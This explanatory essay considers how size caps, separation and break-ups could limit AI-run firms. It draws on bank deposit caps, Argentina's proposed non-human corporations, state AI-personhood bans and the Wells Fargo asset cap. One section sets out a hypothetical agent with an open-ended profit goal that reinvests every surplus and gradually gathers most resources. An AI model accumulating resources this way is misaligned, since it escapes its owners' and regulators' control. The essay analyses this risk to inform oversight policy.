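# Size Caps, Structural Separation and Break-ups as Models for Limiting AI-Run Firms

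## What would it mean to cap an AI-run firm, and why would anyone do it?

Governments have limited the size and scope of private firms for more than a century. In the United States, a bank may not buy another bank if the combined business would hold more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. In 1933 Congress separated ordinary banking from most securities dealing. The Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and the telephone company AT&T gave up its local networks in 1984 to settle a government lawsuit. The reasons differed, but all these measures reflected a concern that one firm could gather more economic or political power than competition and ordinary law could check.

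Businesses run by software again raise the question of whether to limit a firm's size. One proposal would set an absolute limit on the money, computing power or property that an AI system, or a firm it manages, may control. The older limits on banks, oil companies and telephone companies are the nearest thing to evidence about how such a rule would work.

### Agents, AI-run firms and AI companies

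An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself over many steps, such as buying, selling, writing software or signing up for services. A chatbot can tell someone which supplier of printer paper is cheapest, but an agent can also open an account, order the paper and complain if it arrives damaged.

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions, whoever owns it. An AI company builds and sells AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are AI companies, but people manage them. A cap on AI-run firms would not apply to OpenAI as long as people made its decisions. Splitting OpenAI in two would not limit a vending business run by an agent rented from it. An AI developer could also become an AI-run firm if it handed its own management to its models.

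The point at which a firm becomes AI-run is less clear. Many trading houses let software place orders within limits that people set, and few observers would call them AI-run for that reason. The definition depends on who makes the ordinary decisions about what to buy, whom to hire and what to charge. A firm can become AI-run over a year or two without anyone deciding that it should.

### Early businesses with an agent in charge

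In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran an early trial of an AI-run shop. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius managed the small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people did the physical restocking. It was reasonably good at finding suppliers for odd requests. But it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. In about a month its net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to under $800.

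In December 2025 Anthropic described a second phase, with newer models, better bookkeeping tools and branches in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but the agent's judgement was still patchy. It was ready to sign a contract for the future delivery of onions until a member of staff pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. At the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded a similar machine to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red.

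The models in these trials were far weaker than those on sale in late 2026, so the losses are poor evidence of what an agent could earn today. The trials are more informative about ownership. In every case a human organisation supplied the money, owned the stock and could switch the agent off, and the agent had no claim on the profits. The lawyer Pablo Serdán described the same pattern in finance in the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create ‘non-human companies’* (2026). He said agents already execute trades, enter into contracts and move funds on their own, but "always exist within a company with human owners".

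### Why anyone would want a cap

Suppose two agents each run a delivery firm. The first is told to serve a single town well and pay its owner a steady income. This is a bounded goal, because the agent can fully meet it and then has no use for more vans. The second is told to maximise profit without limit, an open-ended goal that more resources always serve better. The first agent passes its surplus to its owner, while the second reinvests all of its surplus in vans, warehouses and computing power. If both are equally good at the work, the second firm grows faster. Over time, agents with open-ended goals come to hold most of the resources, even if nobody plans this or breaks a law.

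Human-run firms pursue profit too, and none has come to own everything, because shareholders take dividends and spend them, good managers are scarce, large organisations grow clumsy, and rivals copy what works. The worry about AI-run firms therefore depends on the further claim that software weakens some of these limits. An AI agent draws no salary and never retires, and a firm that wants another capable manager can start another copy for the price of the computing time. People disagree about the empirical question of how much this would speed up growth. If the human owners of the profit-maximising delivery firm withdraw the money each year and spend it, most of the effect goes away.

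A cap appeals to people who take the worry seriously because it applies even without misconduct, whereas fraud law cannot be used against a firm that grew honestly. Punishment may also deter software less than it deters people. Critics in The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) argue that the threat of prosecution, which helps to keep human executives in line, means little to an algorithm. A limit on resources does not depend on deterring the agent, although people still have to enforce it.

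A cap ignores how a firm grew, so it stops one that sold cheap insulin as surely as one that exploited its customers. It also requires someone to count the firm's assets, and an owner who reaches the limit can simply open a second company.

### Four tools for restraining a firm

Governments that want to restrain a firm have other tools besides a cap, and they often combine them.

A conduct rule governs how a firm behaves, whatever its size or holdings. For example, a restaurant must keep its fridges cold. Similarly, an AI-run firm might have to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI agent.

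A size cap is a fixed upper limit on a firm's resources or market share, and it applies whether or not the firm has done anything wrong. German law, for example, lets a pharmacist run one main pharmacy and up to three branches, no matter how well the pharmacist runs them.

Under structural separation, two lines of business may not have the same owner or controller. Many American states restrict brewers from owning bars, partly so that a brewer cannot keep its rivals' beer off the taps. These restrictions do not limit how large the brewing business can grow.

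A break-up divides one firm into several, by order of a court or by agreement with the government. In the 1984 break-up of AT&T, for example, its local telephone service in the United States passed to new regional companies. Because a break-up is a single event, the new firms are free to grow and merge again unless a lasting rule prevents it.

These tools make different demands on whoever enforces them. To apply a conduct rule, an inspector has to know what the firm is doing, which is harder when agents make thousands of decisions an hour. A cap requires only a number and an honest count, but the count has to include everything the firm controls, including through other companies. Separation requires a clear boundary between two kinds of business, and a break-up requires a firm whose parts can survive as separate businesses.

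### What an AI agent can own today

In law, only persons can own things. Human beings are persons, and so are certain organisations, especially companies, so a company can own a van or sue a customer in its own name. An AI agent is neither a human being nor a company, so, like other software, it cannot own the money in a bank account.

However, it can control property it does not own. An agent with the credentials to a company's account can spend the balance, and the law treats the spending as the company's. Rules on who may hold office restrict this control somewhat. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, only natural persons may sit on a corporation's board, but that rule does not stop the board from adopting whatever an agent recommends. A limit on what agents own would therefore restrict almost nothing at present, while a limit on what they control would have an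 immediate effect but be much harder to write.

### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

Argentina's government proposes to make the human owner optional. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the general companies law, in force since 1972. The bill's most discussed novelty is the non-human corporation, which The Next Web described as an entity that is managed by AI agents or robots and can itself sign contracts and hold assets, with or without human shareholders. María Eugenia Lafuente, general counsel of the advisory firm BDO in Argentina, told the Buenos Aires Herald that it would be the first legislation of its kind in the world.

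Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, presented two forms of company to a Senate committee on 24 June, according to Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026). Software or robots manage the first, the automated company, which is a subtype of the ordinary corporation. It needs no employees but must include the word "Automated" in its name, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval. AI manages the second, the decentralised autonomous operational company, or DAO, which can hire people for particular tasks and runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. "Will this work? We don't know," Sturzenegger told the senators, though he thought the idea well worth trying.

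The draft requires more human involvement than the pitch suggests. Drawing on legal analyses, The Next Web reported that even the DAO needs a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. It also needs a human promoter, who signs the founding document and has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. That liability covers only what the promoter does to set the company up, and it ends once the company is properly on the public register, because the company then takes over those obligations. Article 260 of the draft also requires a DAO's administrators to be human. Members must pass identity checks before buying or transferring its tokens, the digital certificates that stand in for shares.

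Under the bill, the company would have legal personality, as companies always have, and an AI would manage it. The AI itself would not become a legal person, although EFE's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) described the bill in those terms. Article 1 of Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), the government's draft, still defines a company as one or more persons who commit contributions to a lawful activity and share in its gains and losses. That definition is hard to reconcile with the promise of a firm with no shareholders.

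The bill does not appear to cap capital. Article 1 names no amount for the contributions, and Marval's short summary mentions neither a minimum nor a maximum. The summary could have left out a minimum because that would be routine company law, but a law firm would be unlikely to omit something as novel as an upper limit on what an automated company may own. Before the government filed the bill, El Cronista had raised the more basic question of whether an AI could have funds of its own to pay in the initial 25 percent of the capital, or would always depend on a human to provide the money. If a human must always provide it, the backer decides how large an automated company is at birth, and the agent can influence only its later growth.

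Two other provisions in the same summary could affect later attempts to limit these companies. A single-member company could take part in other single-member companies, so one owner could cheaply build a chain of them. Public registries and enforcement authorities could not issue resolutions that restrict or condition the law's provisions, so a regulator who decided that automated companies had grown too large would probably have to ask Congress for the power to cap them.

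President Javier Milei's plan set off a public dispute. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that company law exists to prevent the gap in liability that opens when no human is clearly accountable for a firm's decisions. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari replied that the company's most consequential act was to burn down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, after which it ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the city the Dutch built on the ruins. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI-run entities easier to regulate, because the authorities would have a named structure to deal with instead of software operating out of sight under existing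 law.

Milei's point is useful for a cap because a regulator cannot count the assets of a firm it cannot identify. A register of companies with "Automated" in their names would be a start. Harari's example of the Dutch East India Company is evidence against the idea that a responsible human is enough, since the company had human directors throughout and still came to govern territory. Liability rules determine who pays for harm, but they don't limit how much a firm can accumulate before the harm occurs.

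Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reported on 11 August that the governing party had revived the stalled bill and restarted the committee debate despite criticism. The party retreated nine days later, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that a new text would require a responsible natural or legal person, and the newspaper took this to rule out a company with no human participation. But a legal person can itself be a company, and Bullrich spoke of a managing body with at least one legal person fit to control the automated systems. The responsible party could therefore be another company, which would leave the human further removed from the AI-run firm than the headlines implied.

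A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies and DAOs, but its title and summary include human responsibility and the identification of real owners. It would set different rules for micro, small and medium-sized firms, but the summary includes no limit on growth. The government's measure was still a bill on 27 September, when EFE quoted experts who called it a leap into the void.

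### American states that set the limit at zero

Several American states have instead moved to deny AI legal personhood. In 2022 Idaho denied personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood in an AI. Concern about AI accumulating wealth was only one motive. Campaigners elsewhere had been seeking legal rights for rivers and lakes, and the Utah law also covers bodies of water, land and plants.

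These three laws address personhood and only imply the consequences for property. Two bills from 2025 were more explicit. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced by Representative Thaddeus Claggett in September, would declare AI systems nonsentient, forbid them to own real estate, intellectual property or financial accounts, and bar them from serving as company officers, directors or managers. Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act was similar.

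For the agent itself, a ban on owning property is a size cap of zero. The rule is easy to apply, because nobody has to value anything or argue about whether the agent is just under the threshold. But the personhood laws bind only the agent, so a company that people own and an agent runs is still an ordinary legal person in Idaho or Utah and may hold as much as any other company. Ohio's bill would also bar an agent from formal management posts, but it would leave the assets with the people or organisations behind the AI and set no limit on the total. Since 2021, Wyoming has let a limited liability company register as a DAO and leave its management to an algorithm. The A-corp (short for algorithmic corporation) is a proposed legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. It too would set no limit on what the firm could hold, even though the agent would own nothing.

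## How does the 10 percent limit on bank deposits work, and what has it stopped?

Any size cap above zero needs a number and an agreed way of counting towards it, and the United States has had both for bank deposits since 1994. Federal law bars a bank from making an acquisition that would take it past 10 percent of the country's deposits. Banks can still pass that share through their own growth, and the two largest, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, are both above it.

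### The bargain of 1994

For most of the twentieth century, an American bank could expand into another state only if that state allowed it. Under the old federal rule, quoted in the historical notes to the U.S. Code, a bank holding company (a company that exists mainly to own banks) could buy a bank in another state only if that state's statutes expressly allowed it, "and not merely by implication". By the early 1990s many states allowed such purchases, some only by companies from neighbouring states, but a bank that wanted a national network still needed permission from each state's legislature.

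Congress removed most of these barriers in September 1994 with the *Riegle-Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act*. The Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies, could now allow one to buy a bank in another state even if that state's law prohibited the purchase. From June 1997, banks in different states could also merge into a single bank, unless one of the states had passed a law against such mergers in the meantime.

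The Act also contained protections for people who feared national banks. States could still shield a new bank from outside buyers for up to five years after it opened. Out-of-state banks could not open branches mainly to collect deposits. If a bank's lending in a state was much lower, relative to its deposits there, than that of the state's own banks, regulators could examine whether it was serving local borrowers and order branches to close if it was not. No bank could use its new freedom to buy more than a set share of deposits, nationally or in any one state.

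Congress did not explain in the statute why it chose 10 percent, but the neighbouring provisions make the motive fairly clear. Congress was removing the states' veto, which had prevented a few distant banks from collecting the whole country's savings.

### What the law forbids

Under the U.S. Code, the Federal Reserve may not approve a holding company's purchase of a bank outside its home state if the company already controls more than 10 percent of US deposits, or would after the purchase. The total includes all US deposits at federally insured institutions, including the uninsured part of large accounts. Insured institutions under common control count as one. A similar rule for mergers between banks in different states, which ILSR's *Market Share Cap* reproduces, has the same threshold but exempts mergers between banks already in the same group.

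Within a state, a buyer's share of deposits must stay below 30 percent, whereas nationally it may reach exactly 10 percent. The state limit applies only if the buyer already has a bank or branch in a state where the target operates, so a bank entering a state for the first time may buy a very large bank there. A state may set a higher or lower limit if it treats local and outside banks alike, and its banking supervisor may approve a deal above the 30 percent default.

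Suppose that all deposits total $20 trillion, which puts the national limit at $2 trillion. A bank with $1.9 trillion, or 9.5 percent, may not buy a healthy out-of-state bank with $150 billion, because together they would have $2.05 trillion, or 10.25 percent. It may buy one with $100 billion, which would bring it to exactly 10 percent. It could also buy the larger bank if it first let $50 billion of its own deposits move to other banks.

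Now suppose the bank buys no other banks. It offers better interest rates and a good phone app, and over several years it attracts $0.6 trillion of new deposits, bringing its total to $2.5 trillion. If no other bank had grown, its share would be about 12 percent, and none of that growth would have needed a regulator's approval. The only consequence is that the bank may not acquire a healthy bank in another state, even one with a single branch.

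Counting deposits is relatively easy because every insured bank already reports them to regulators each quarter, and the figures are public. The Federal Reserve still has to decide what to include. It leaves out deposits held in foreign offices and adds interest that a bank owes its depositors but has not yet paid. In 2007, when some banks had moved to a new reporting form and others had not, it used two formulas side by side. Nobody files a comparable quarterly return for the money or computing power that AI agents control, so a cap on AI-run firms would first require creating one.

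### Capping purchases is different from capping size

A rule about purchases is much easier to administer than a ceiling on size. A bank already needs permission to buy another bank, so the regulator can refuse before the purchase happens. But a bank could cross a ceiling on size without applying for anything, for example on a payday when its customers' wages arrive, and someone would then have to make it turn depositors away or sell part of its business.

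Another argument for limiting acquisitions but not other growth is fairness, because a bank that attracts customers has offered them something they prefer, while one that buys a competitor has removed a rival. This argument is weaker when customers find it hard to switch banks, or choose the largest bank because they expect the government to rescue it.

Congress has never set a general ceiling on the size of banks. The Senate rejected one, the Brown-Kaufman amendment, in 2010. The Federal Reserve's 2018 asset cap on Wells Fargo applied only to that bank.

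This difference determines how useful the precedent is for AI-run firms. An agent with an open-ended goal can keep reinvesting its firm's profits without buying a rival, and a Riegle-Neal rule would not restrict that kind of growth. Human-run firms often buy others because hiring and training people takes years, and an acquisition brings a working organisation. A firm that can copy its agents has less need to do this. It may still want a competitor's warehouses, licences or customers, so a limit on purchases would slow it somewhat, but it could still do most of its growing without acquisitions.

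The bank cap is also a percentage of total deposits, so it rises as deposits grow. The total was about $6.8 trillion in June 2007, which put the cap near $683 billion. Deposits at commercial banks reached $19.5 trillion by February 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Banking System Conditions*. Ten percent of that is $1.95 trillion, although this count leaves out some of the institutions that the cap includes. The size a bank could reach through mergers had nearly tripled without any vote in Congress. A percentage cap limits a firm's size relative to others in its market. The cap proposed for AI-run firms is usually a fixed amount, which inflation would make tighter every year unless somebody revised it.

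### How Bank of America reached 11.9 percent

Bank of America came close to the 10 percent cap several times in the 2000s, and the Federal Reserve's decisions on its purchases are the best record of how the cap worked. On 8 March 2004 the Federal Reserve (2004) approved Bank of America's merger with FleetBoston, a large New England bank, in an order that set out the method it went on using to count deposits. Bank of America's next purchase, the credit card company MBNA, left it with 9.7 percent of deposits (CU Times, *Federal Reserve Approves MBNA/Bank of America Merger*, 2006).

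By June 2007 Bank of America's share had fallen to 9.01 percent, which left room to buy LaSalle, a Chicago bank. Several people who wrote to the Federal Reserve about the deal doubted that it fit under the cap. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Bank Holding Company* (2007) shows that Bank of America had $615.4 billion in deposits and LaSalle's parent had $59.1 billion, together 9.88 percent of the national total. That was about $8 billion below the cap, so the Federal Reserve would have had to refuse the deal if LaSalle's parent had held $70 billion.

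A footnote to the same order discusses Bank of America's recent purchase of shares in Countrywide, a large mortgage lender that owned a savings association, a type of deposit-taking institution that traditionally makes home loans. The shares carried no votes, although Bank of America could convert them into another class of stock. The Federal Reserve judged that the stake did not amount to control, so the savings association was not an affiliate of Bank of America and none of its deposits counted toward the cap. The legal rule that decides when separate companies count as one is called a control test, and its result can depend heavily on the form of an investment. Bank of America bought all of Countrywide the following year. The cap did not block that purchase either, because a savings association was not a "bank" for this purpose.

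The same definition allowed Bank of America to buy Merrill Lynch, an investment bank, in a deal agreed in September 2008. By then Bank of America had 10.8 percent of deposits, so the law barred it from buying any healthy commercial bank in another state. Merrill took deposits through two subsidiaries, a federal savings bank and a Utah industrial loan company, which is a state-chartered lender that may accept insured deposits. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of a Savings Association* explains in its sixth footnote that the prohibition did not apply because neither subsidiary met the statutory definition of a bank. The Federal Reserve approved the purchase, which raised Bank of America's share of deposits to 11.9 percent.

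Congress had used a broad definition for counting deposits and a narrow one for deciding which purchases to check. Deposits at a savings association went into the total, so Merrill's would count against Bank of America the next time it tried to buy a commercial bank. But buying a savings association did not trigger the test. American Banker, a trade newspaper, remarked that the approval proved some rules to be "very notional". That is a little unfair to the Federal Reserve, which applied the law as Congress had written it. The fault was in the drafting, which left a gap that a company with good lawyers could find.

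The Merrill case also showed a weakness in measuring a bank's size by its deposits. Merrill had about $875 billion in assets but only $77.8 billion in deposits, because investment banks borrow most of their money in the financial markets. Bank of America's assets rose by about half, from $1.8 trillion to $2.7 trillion, while its share of deposits rose by 1.1 percentage points.

### What Congress changed in 2010

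The Dodd-Frank Act, the overhaul of financial regulation that followed the crisis, dealt with both problems. Section 623 extended the 10 percent deposit cap to interstate purchases of any insured deposit-taking institution, whatever its charter. Had it been in force in 2008, Bank of America would have had to exclude Merrill's two subsidiaries from the purchase or show that they were in danger of failing. The section still covers only interstate deals and does not limit organic growth.

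Section 622 added a separate cap based on liabilities, broadly what a firm owes. Under the U.S. Code, a financial company may not merge with or buy another company if its liabilities would then exceed 10 percent of those of all financial companies. The cap applies to banks and their holding companies, foreign banks with American operations and certain other large financial firms that the Federal Reserve supervises. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American financial regulators, studied the cap in FSOC (2011) and described its aim as financial stability and an end to the perception that large firms were "too big to fail". The aim in 1994 was different. A failing investment bank can do great damage even if it has hardly any depositors.

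The formula does not use the liabilities on a company's balance sheet. For an American firm it is

liabilities = risk-weighted assets − regulatory capital

with an adjustment for items that the rules already deduct from capital. Regulatory capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before anyone else loses. To find risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk. Suppose a bank has $2 trillion in government bonds with a weight of zero, $1 trillion in business loans with a weight of 100 percent, and $0.15 trillion in capital. Its liabilities under the formula are $0.85 trillion. On an ordinary balance sheet it would owe $2.85 trillion.

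This method lets a bank grow larger if it holds safe assets, which suits a rule about financial stability. It would suit a rule about economic power much less well, because an AI-run firm with a trillion dollars in safe government bonds could still use them to buy a great deal of computing power.

The Federal Reserve carries out section 622 through Regulation XX and publishes the industry total each year. Govly's *Federal Reserve System Notice* (2026) gives the latest figure as about $23.85 trillion. The resulting limit of roughly $2.38 trillion applies from July 2026 to June 2027. A bank may grow past the limit as long as an acquisition doesn't take it there, but once past it, the bank generally may not make acquisitions. The title of one summary of the notice, *New Cap Bars Banks From Topping $2.38 Trillion*, is therefore wrong.

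Section 622 has exceptions too. With the Federal Reserve's written consent, a company over the limit may buy a failing bank, make a purchase that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) assists, or do a deal that adds only a trivial amount to its liabilities.

### First Republic and the exception for failing banks

The deposit cap has had an exception for failing banks since 1994. Regulators may waive the cap if the bank being bought is "in default or in danger of default", or if the FDIC, which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, helps pay for the deal. The usual argument for the exception is that failing banks must be sold quickly. A bank often fails on a Friday, and the FDIC wants its customers to have access to their money on Monday morning. Few buyers can take over a large bank in a weekend, and those that can tend to be large themselves.

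First Republic, a San Francisco bank, failed in the spring of 2023. JPMorgan was already above the 10 percent limit and could not have bought First Republic while it was healthy, but the limit did not stop it from buying a failed bank, and it completed the purchase on 1 May. Representative Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts later told the House that First Republic had nearly $230 billion in assets and $103 billion in deposits, and that several medium-sized banks had wanted to buy it (Congressional Record, 2026). He also said that the FDIC agreed to bear 80 percent of the credit losses on the loans covered by its agreement with JPMorgan, and that JPMorgan soon announced plans to close about a quarter of First Republic's 84 branches.

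Lynch chose facts that supported the bill he was arguing for. First Republic held well under 1 percent of American deposits, so the purchase barely changed JPMorgan's share. But the case shows that the cap does not stop the largest bank from buying a rival in a crisis, when rivals are weak and it has the most to gain.

Another law makes this more likely. After the savings and loan failures of the 1980s, Congress told the FDIC to handle failed banks in whichever way cost its insurance fund least. French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who opened the House debate, called that good policy in principle, but said the largest banks could now always "bid $1 more". The FDIC then has to choose a large bank's bid, even though the cap is meant to restrain such banks.

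Lynch's bill, the Failing Bank Acquisition Fairness Act, passed the House on 14 July 2026 with support from both parties. Under the bill, regulators could waive the deposit caps or the liabilities cap only if the FDIC had no qualified bid from a buyer under the cap and there was "clear and convincing evidence" that the deal was necessary to prevent serious economic disruption or a threat to financial stability. A qualified bidder would need enough capital and good management, and the resulting bank would have to be well capitalised. The FDIC would have to ignore bids that broke the caps when it worked out the cheapest way to resolve the failing bank. Within 30 days of any waiver, regulators would have to explain it to Congress and list the other bids they had considered.

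The bill has a cost that its supporters said little about. If JPMorgan offers a billion dollars more than a regional bank for a failed lender, refusing its bid leaves the insurance fund with a billion dollars less. That may be worth paying to keep the largest bank from growing, but the cost falls on banks, whose premiums finance the fund.

A cap on AI-run firms would face the same pressure. If a firm that handled a city's food deliveries collapsed, the authorities would look for a buyer that could put its own agents to work by the next morning, and that buyer would most likely be a firm near the limit. It seems better to write an exception in advance, with conditions like those in Lynch's bill, than to have officials improvise one over a weekend.

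### What the states did with their own caps

The states' 30 percent limits proved less durable than the national one. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), which campaigns for local ownership of business, compared each state's cap in 1998 and 2008. In 1998 only Michigan and Utah had no cap. By 2008 another 17 states and the District of Columbia had abolished theirs, including California, New York, Florida, Illinois and Pennsylvania.

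Seven states raised their caps over the same decade. Oklahoma's went from 12.25 to 20 percent, Nebraska's from 14 to 22, and Alaska's from 30 to 50. Only Kentucky and New Mexico lowered theirs. Some states kept strict limits, including Missouri, which stayed at 13 percent throughout.

ILSR attributes many of the repeals to lobbying by the banking industry, and says the bills often passed without public discussion or local press coverage. ILSR is not neutral, but its account is plausible. A bank close to a state's limit knows what a repeal is worth to it, while an ordinary depositor has probably never heard of the limit. Legislators may instead have thought the caps unnecessary, since ordinary competition law still applied to every merger. Either way, a state cap lasted only as long as the state's legislature wanted to keep it. If Congress left limits on AI-run firms to the states, legislatures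 would probably repeal them over time too, especially if states competed to attract such firms.

### The merger wave of 2025 and 2026

Recent changes in Washington have not altered the 10 percent figure. Lynch's proposal also appears as section 703 of a larger banking package in the House Rules Committee's *Rules Committee Print 119-35*. Williams (2026) reported on 22 July, in *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*, that the House had passed a set of banking measures. This appears to be the same package, and it would need 60 votes in the Senate.

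Regulators have meanwhile sped up mergers that stay below the 10 percent limit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, restored a fast-track procedure in May 2025, and the FDIC dropped its 2024 merger policy two months later. In September 2026 the FDIC proposed new timelines for handling applications (Sanneh 2026, *FDIC proposes faster merger reviews, preemption for state banks*). The median time to complete a deal fell from 187 days in 2024 to 94 days in 2026, according to Monteiro (2026), *U.S. Banks' Urge to Merge*.

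Monteiro's account of this wave offers some evidence about the cap, because none of the buyers he names is JPMorgan or Bank of America, although he describes conditions that favour mergers and an industry with plenty of spare capital. Fifth Third bought Comerica for $10.9 billion and became the ninth-largest American bank. Spain's Santander paid $12.2 billion for Webster, and PNC, Huntington and Pinnacle also bought or merged with other firms. Wells Fargo, the third-largest holder of deposits, is still below 10 percent and has some room to buy.

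### Did the cap keep banks smaller?

Deals that the cap prevents leave little record. A bank's lawyers can calculate whether a deal would break the rule before they file, so few applications that do will ever reach the Federal Reserve. The evidence that the cap changed what banks bought is therefore circumstantial.

The evidence that the cap has limited purchases is still fairly good. Two purchases brought Bank of America to within 0.3 percentage points of the cap. Once it was over the cap, it bought Merrill, whose deposits the cap did not cover. But Merrill was for sale because it was in trouble, and Bank of America might have wanted it under any rules. The two largest banks may also have stayed out of the recent wave of purchases for other reasons, such as competition law or fear of a political row. JPMorgan's winning bid for First Republic, a sizeable bank that the law allowed it to buy,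 suggests that the largest banks had not simply lost interest in buying.

Lynch told the House that the number of commercial banks had fallen by about half in the three decades since 1994, and that JPMorgan was approaching $5 trillion in assets. Those who think the cap failed can cite both figures, but the fall in the number of banks is a poor test of the cap. Most of the banks that disappeared were small, and a merger of two small banks comes nowhere near the 10 percent limit. The Act that created the cap also opened the way for mergers across state lines, so a decline was to be expected.

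JPMorgan's size is better evidence, because it shows how little the cap can do about a bank that attracts deposits without acquiring other banks. The cap prevents JPMorgan and Bank of America from merging as long as both are healthy. Without it, only competition law and the other approval rules could block the merger. The cap was never strict enough to keep banking spread among many firms. Ten banks could each reach 10 percent through mergers alone, and together hold every deposit in the country, without breaking the national limit.

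## Has a regulator ever held one large firm to a fixed size?

The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's total assets from February 2018 until mid-2025. The bank could hold no more than about $1.95 trillion, its size at the end of 2017. The cap covered growth from mergers, new customers and the bank's own profits, whereas the 1994 deposit limit restricts only growth through buying other banks.

The Federal Reserve imposed this cap in response to misconduct and promised to lift it once the bank had reformed, so it was not a size cap in the strict sense.

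### The fake accounts

For nearly 20 years, under an initiative named "Going for Gr-Eight", Wells Fargo pressed its staff to sell each customer at least eight products. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2025), employees who could not meet their targets opened accounts that no customer had requested, and some made up email addresses such as "noname@wellsfargo.com" to enrol people in online banking. The bank fired some of the employees who reported the practice. It eventually estimated that about 3.5 million accounts might be fake.

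Two other federal regulators issued orders against the bank over its sales practices in September 2016. Further abuses came to light, including in car loans. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) blamed the way the whole firm was run. Management had put growth first without building the controls to manage the risks, so serious problems did not reach the board as they should have. The ban on growth therefore stopped the bank from pursuing its main goal until it built those controls.

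### What the order required

Paragraph 5 of the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's total consolidated assets at the level the bank had reported for 31 December 2017. Consolidated assets include those of subsidiaries, so the bank could not make room by moving loans into another company it owned.

At the end of each quarter, the Federal Reserve took the bank's average assets for that quarter and for the quarter before, and the mean of the two had to be at or below this ceiling. Suppose assets averaged $1.92 trillion in the spring and $1.97 trillion in the summer. The summer figure is above the ceiling, but the mean is $1.945 trillion, so the bank has complied. This solves the payday problem, because a few days over the ceiling do not force the bank to turn anyone away.

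Before the Federal Reserve would lift the cap, Wells Fargo had to write two plans within 60 days, one to improve board oversight and one to improve risk control. The Federal Reserve had to accept the plans, the bank had to carry them out, and outside experts had to review the results to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction. That review was due by 30 September 2018. The order also required a second review of whether the improvements worked and would last, but the bank did not have to pass it before the cap was lifted. Officials confirmed at the time that the cap could end before the rest of the order (ThinkAdvisor, 2018).

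Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) reports that the bank's executives at first hoped to be free of the cap by the end of 2018. The Federal Reserve rejected their first plan that year. The executives twice pushed back their forecast and then withdrew it, and in August 2020 the Federal Reserve was still waiting for a new plan.

### How the bank stayed under the ceiling

A deposit is a debt the bank owes its customer, but the cash that comes with it is an asset. A bank that accepts a billion dollars from a company therefore adds a billion dollars to its assets, even if it only keeps the money at the Federal Reserve for a thin margin. A billion dollars of credit card loans counts the same toward the cap and usually earns far more, so Wells Fargo had an obvious reason to give up the corporate cash.

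Wells Fargo began shrinking almost at once. In the first quarter of 2018 it pushed out $15 billion of deposits from other financial institutions in direct response to the order, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*, in the trade publication Risk.net. By the end of the year its assets had fallen by $56 billion, to $1.895 trillion (*Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo*), about 3 percent below the ceiling. It also ran down its spare cash and did more short-term lending against securities.

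In a note quoted by Banking Dive, Chris Kotowski, an analyst at the investment firm Oppenheimer, called the cap "an absurd penalty" because it counted every dollar of assets equally, which encouraged the bank to get rid of its safest assets first. The early figures partly support him. *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo* reports that risk-weighted assets rose from 64.6 to 65.8 percent of the bank's total assets during 2018, while other large American banks became less risky by the same measure. But total risk-weighted assets fell slightly, so the bank was smaller and a little riskier per dollar. The effect did not build up over time, and by early 2025 the bank's risk per dollar had lagged behind that of its peers, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*.

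Wells Fargo also found ways to earn money without holding more assets. It sold loans to investors and built up its corporate and investment banking, where IFR reported that revenue grew under the cap. Todd Baker of Columbia University told Banking Dive that the restrictions had probably made Wells Fargo a better and more efficient bank. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use an asset cap to limit economic power. An AI-run firm under a similar cap could rent its warehouses and computers, pay its profits out to its owner and handle far more business than one would expect from its balance sheet.

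### The pandemic exception

In April 2020 the United States government began a $350 billion programme of emergency loans, made through banks, to help small businesses keep paying their staff. Wells Fargo, one of the country's main lenders to such businesses, offered the loans only to non-profits and firms with fewer than 50 employees. To stay under the cap, it also limited total applications to $10 billion, and it reached that limit within days, as Price reported for Reuters. More than 170,000 customers had expressed interest in the first two days, according to Banking Exchange.

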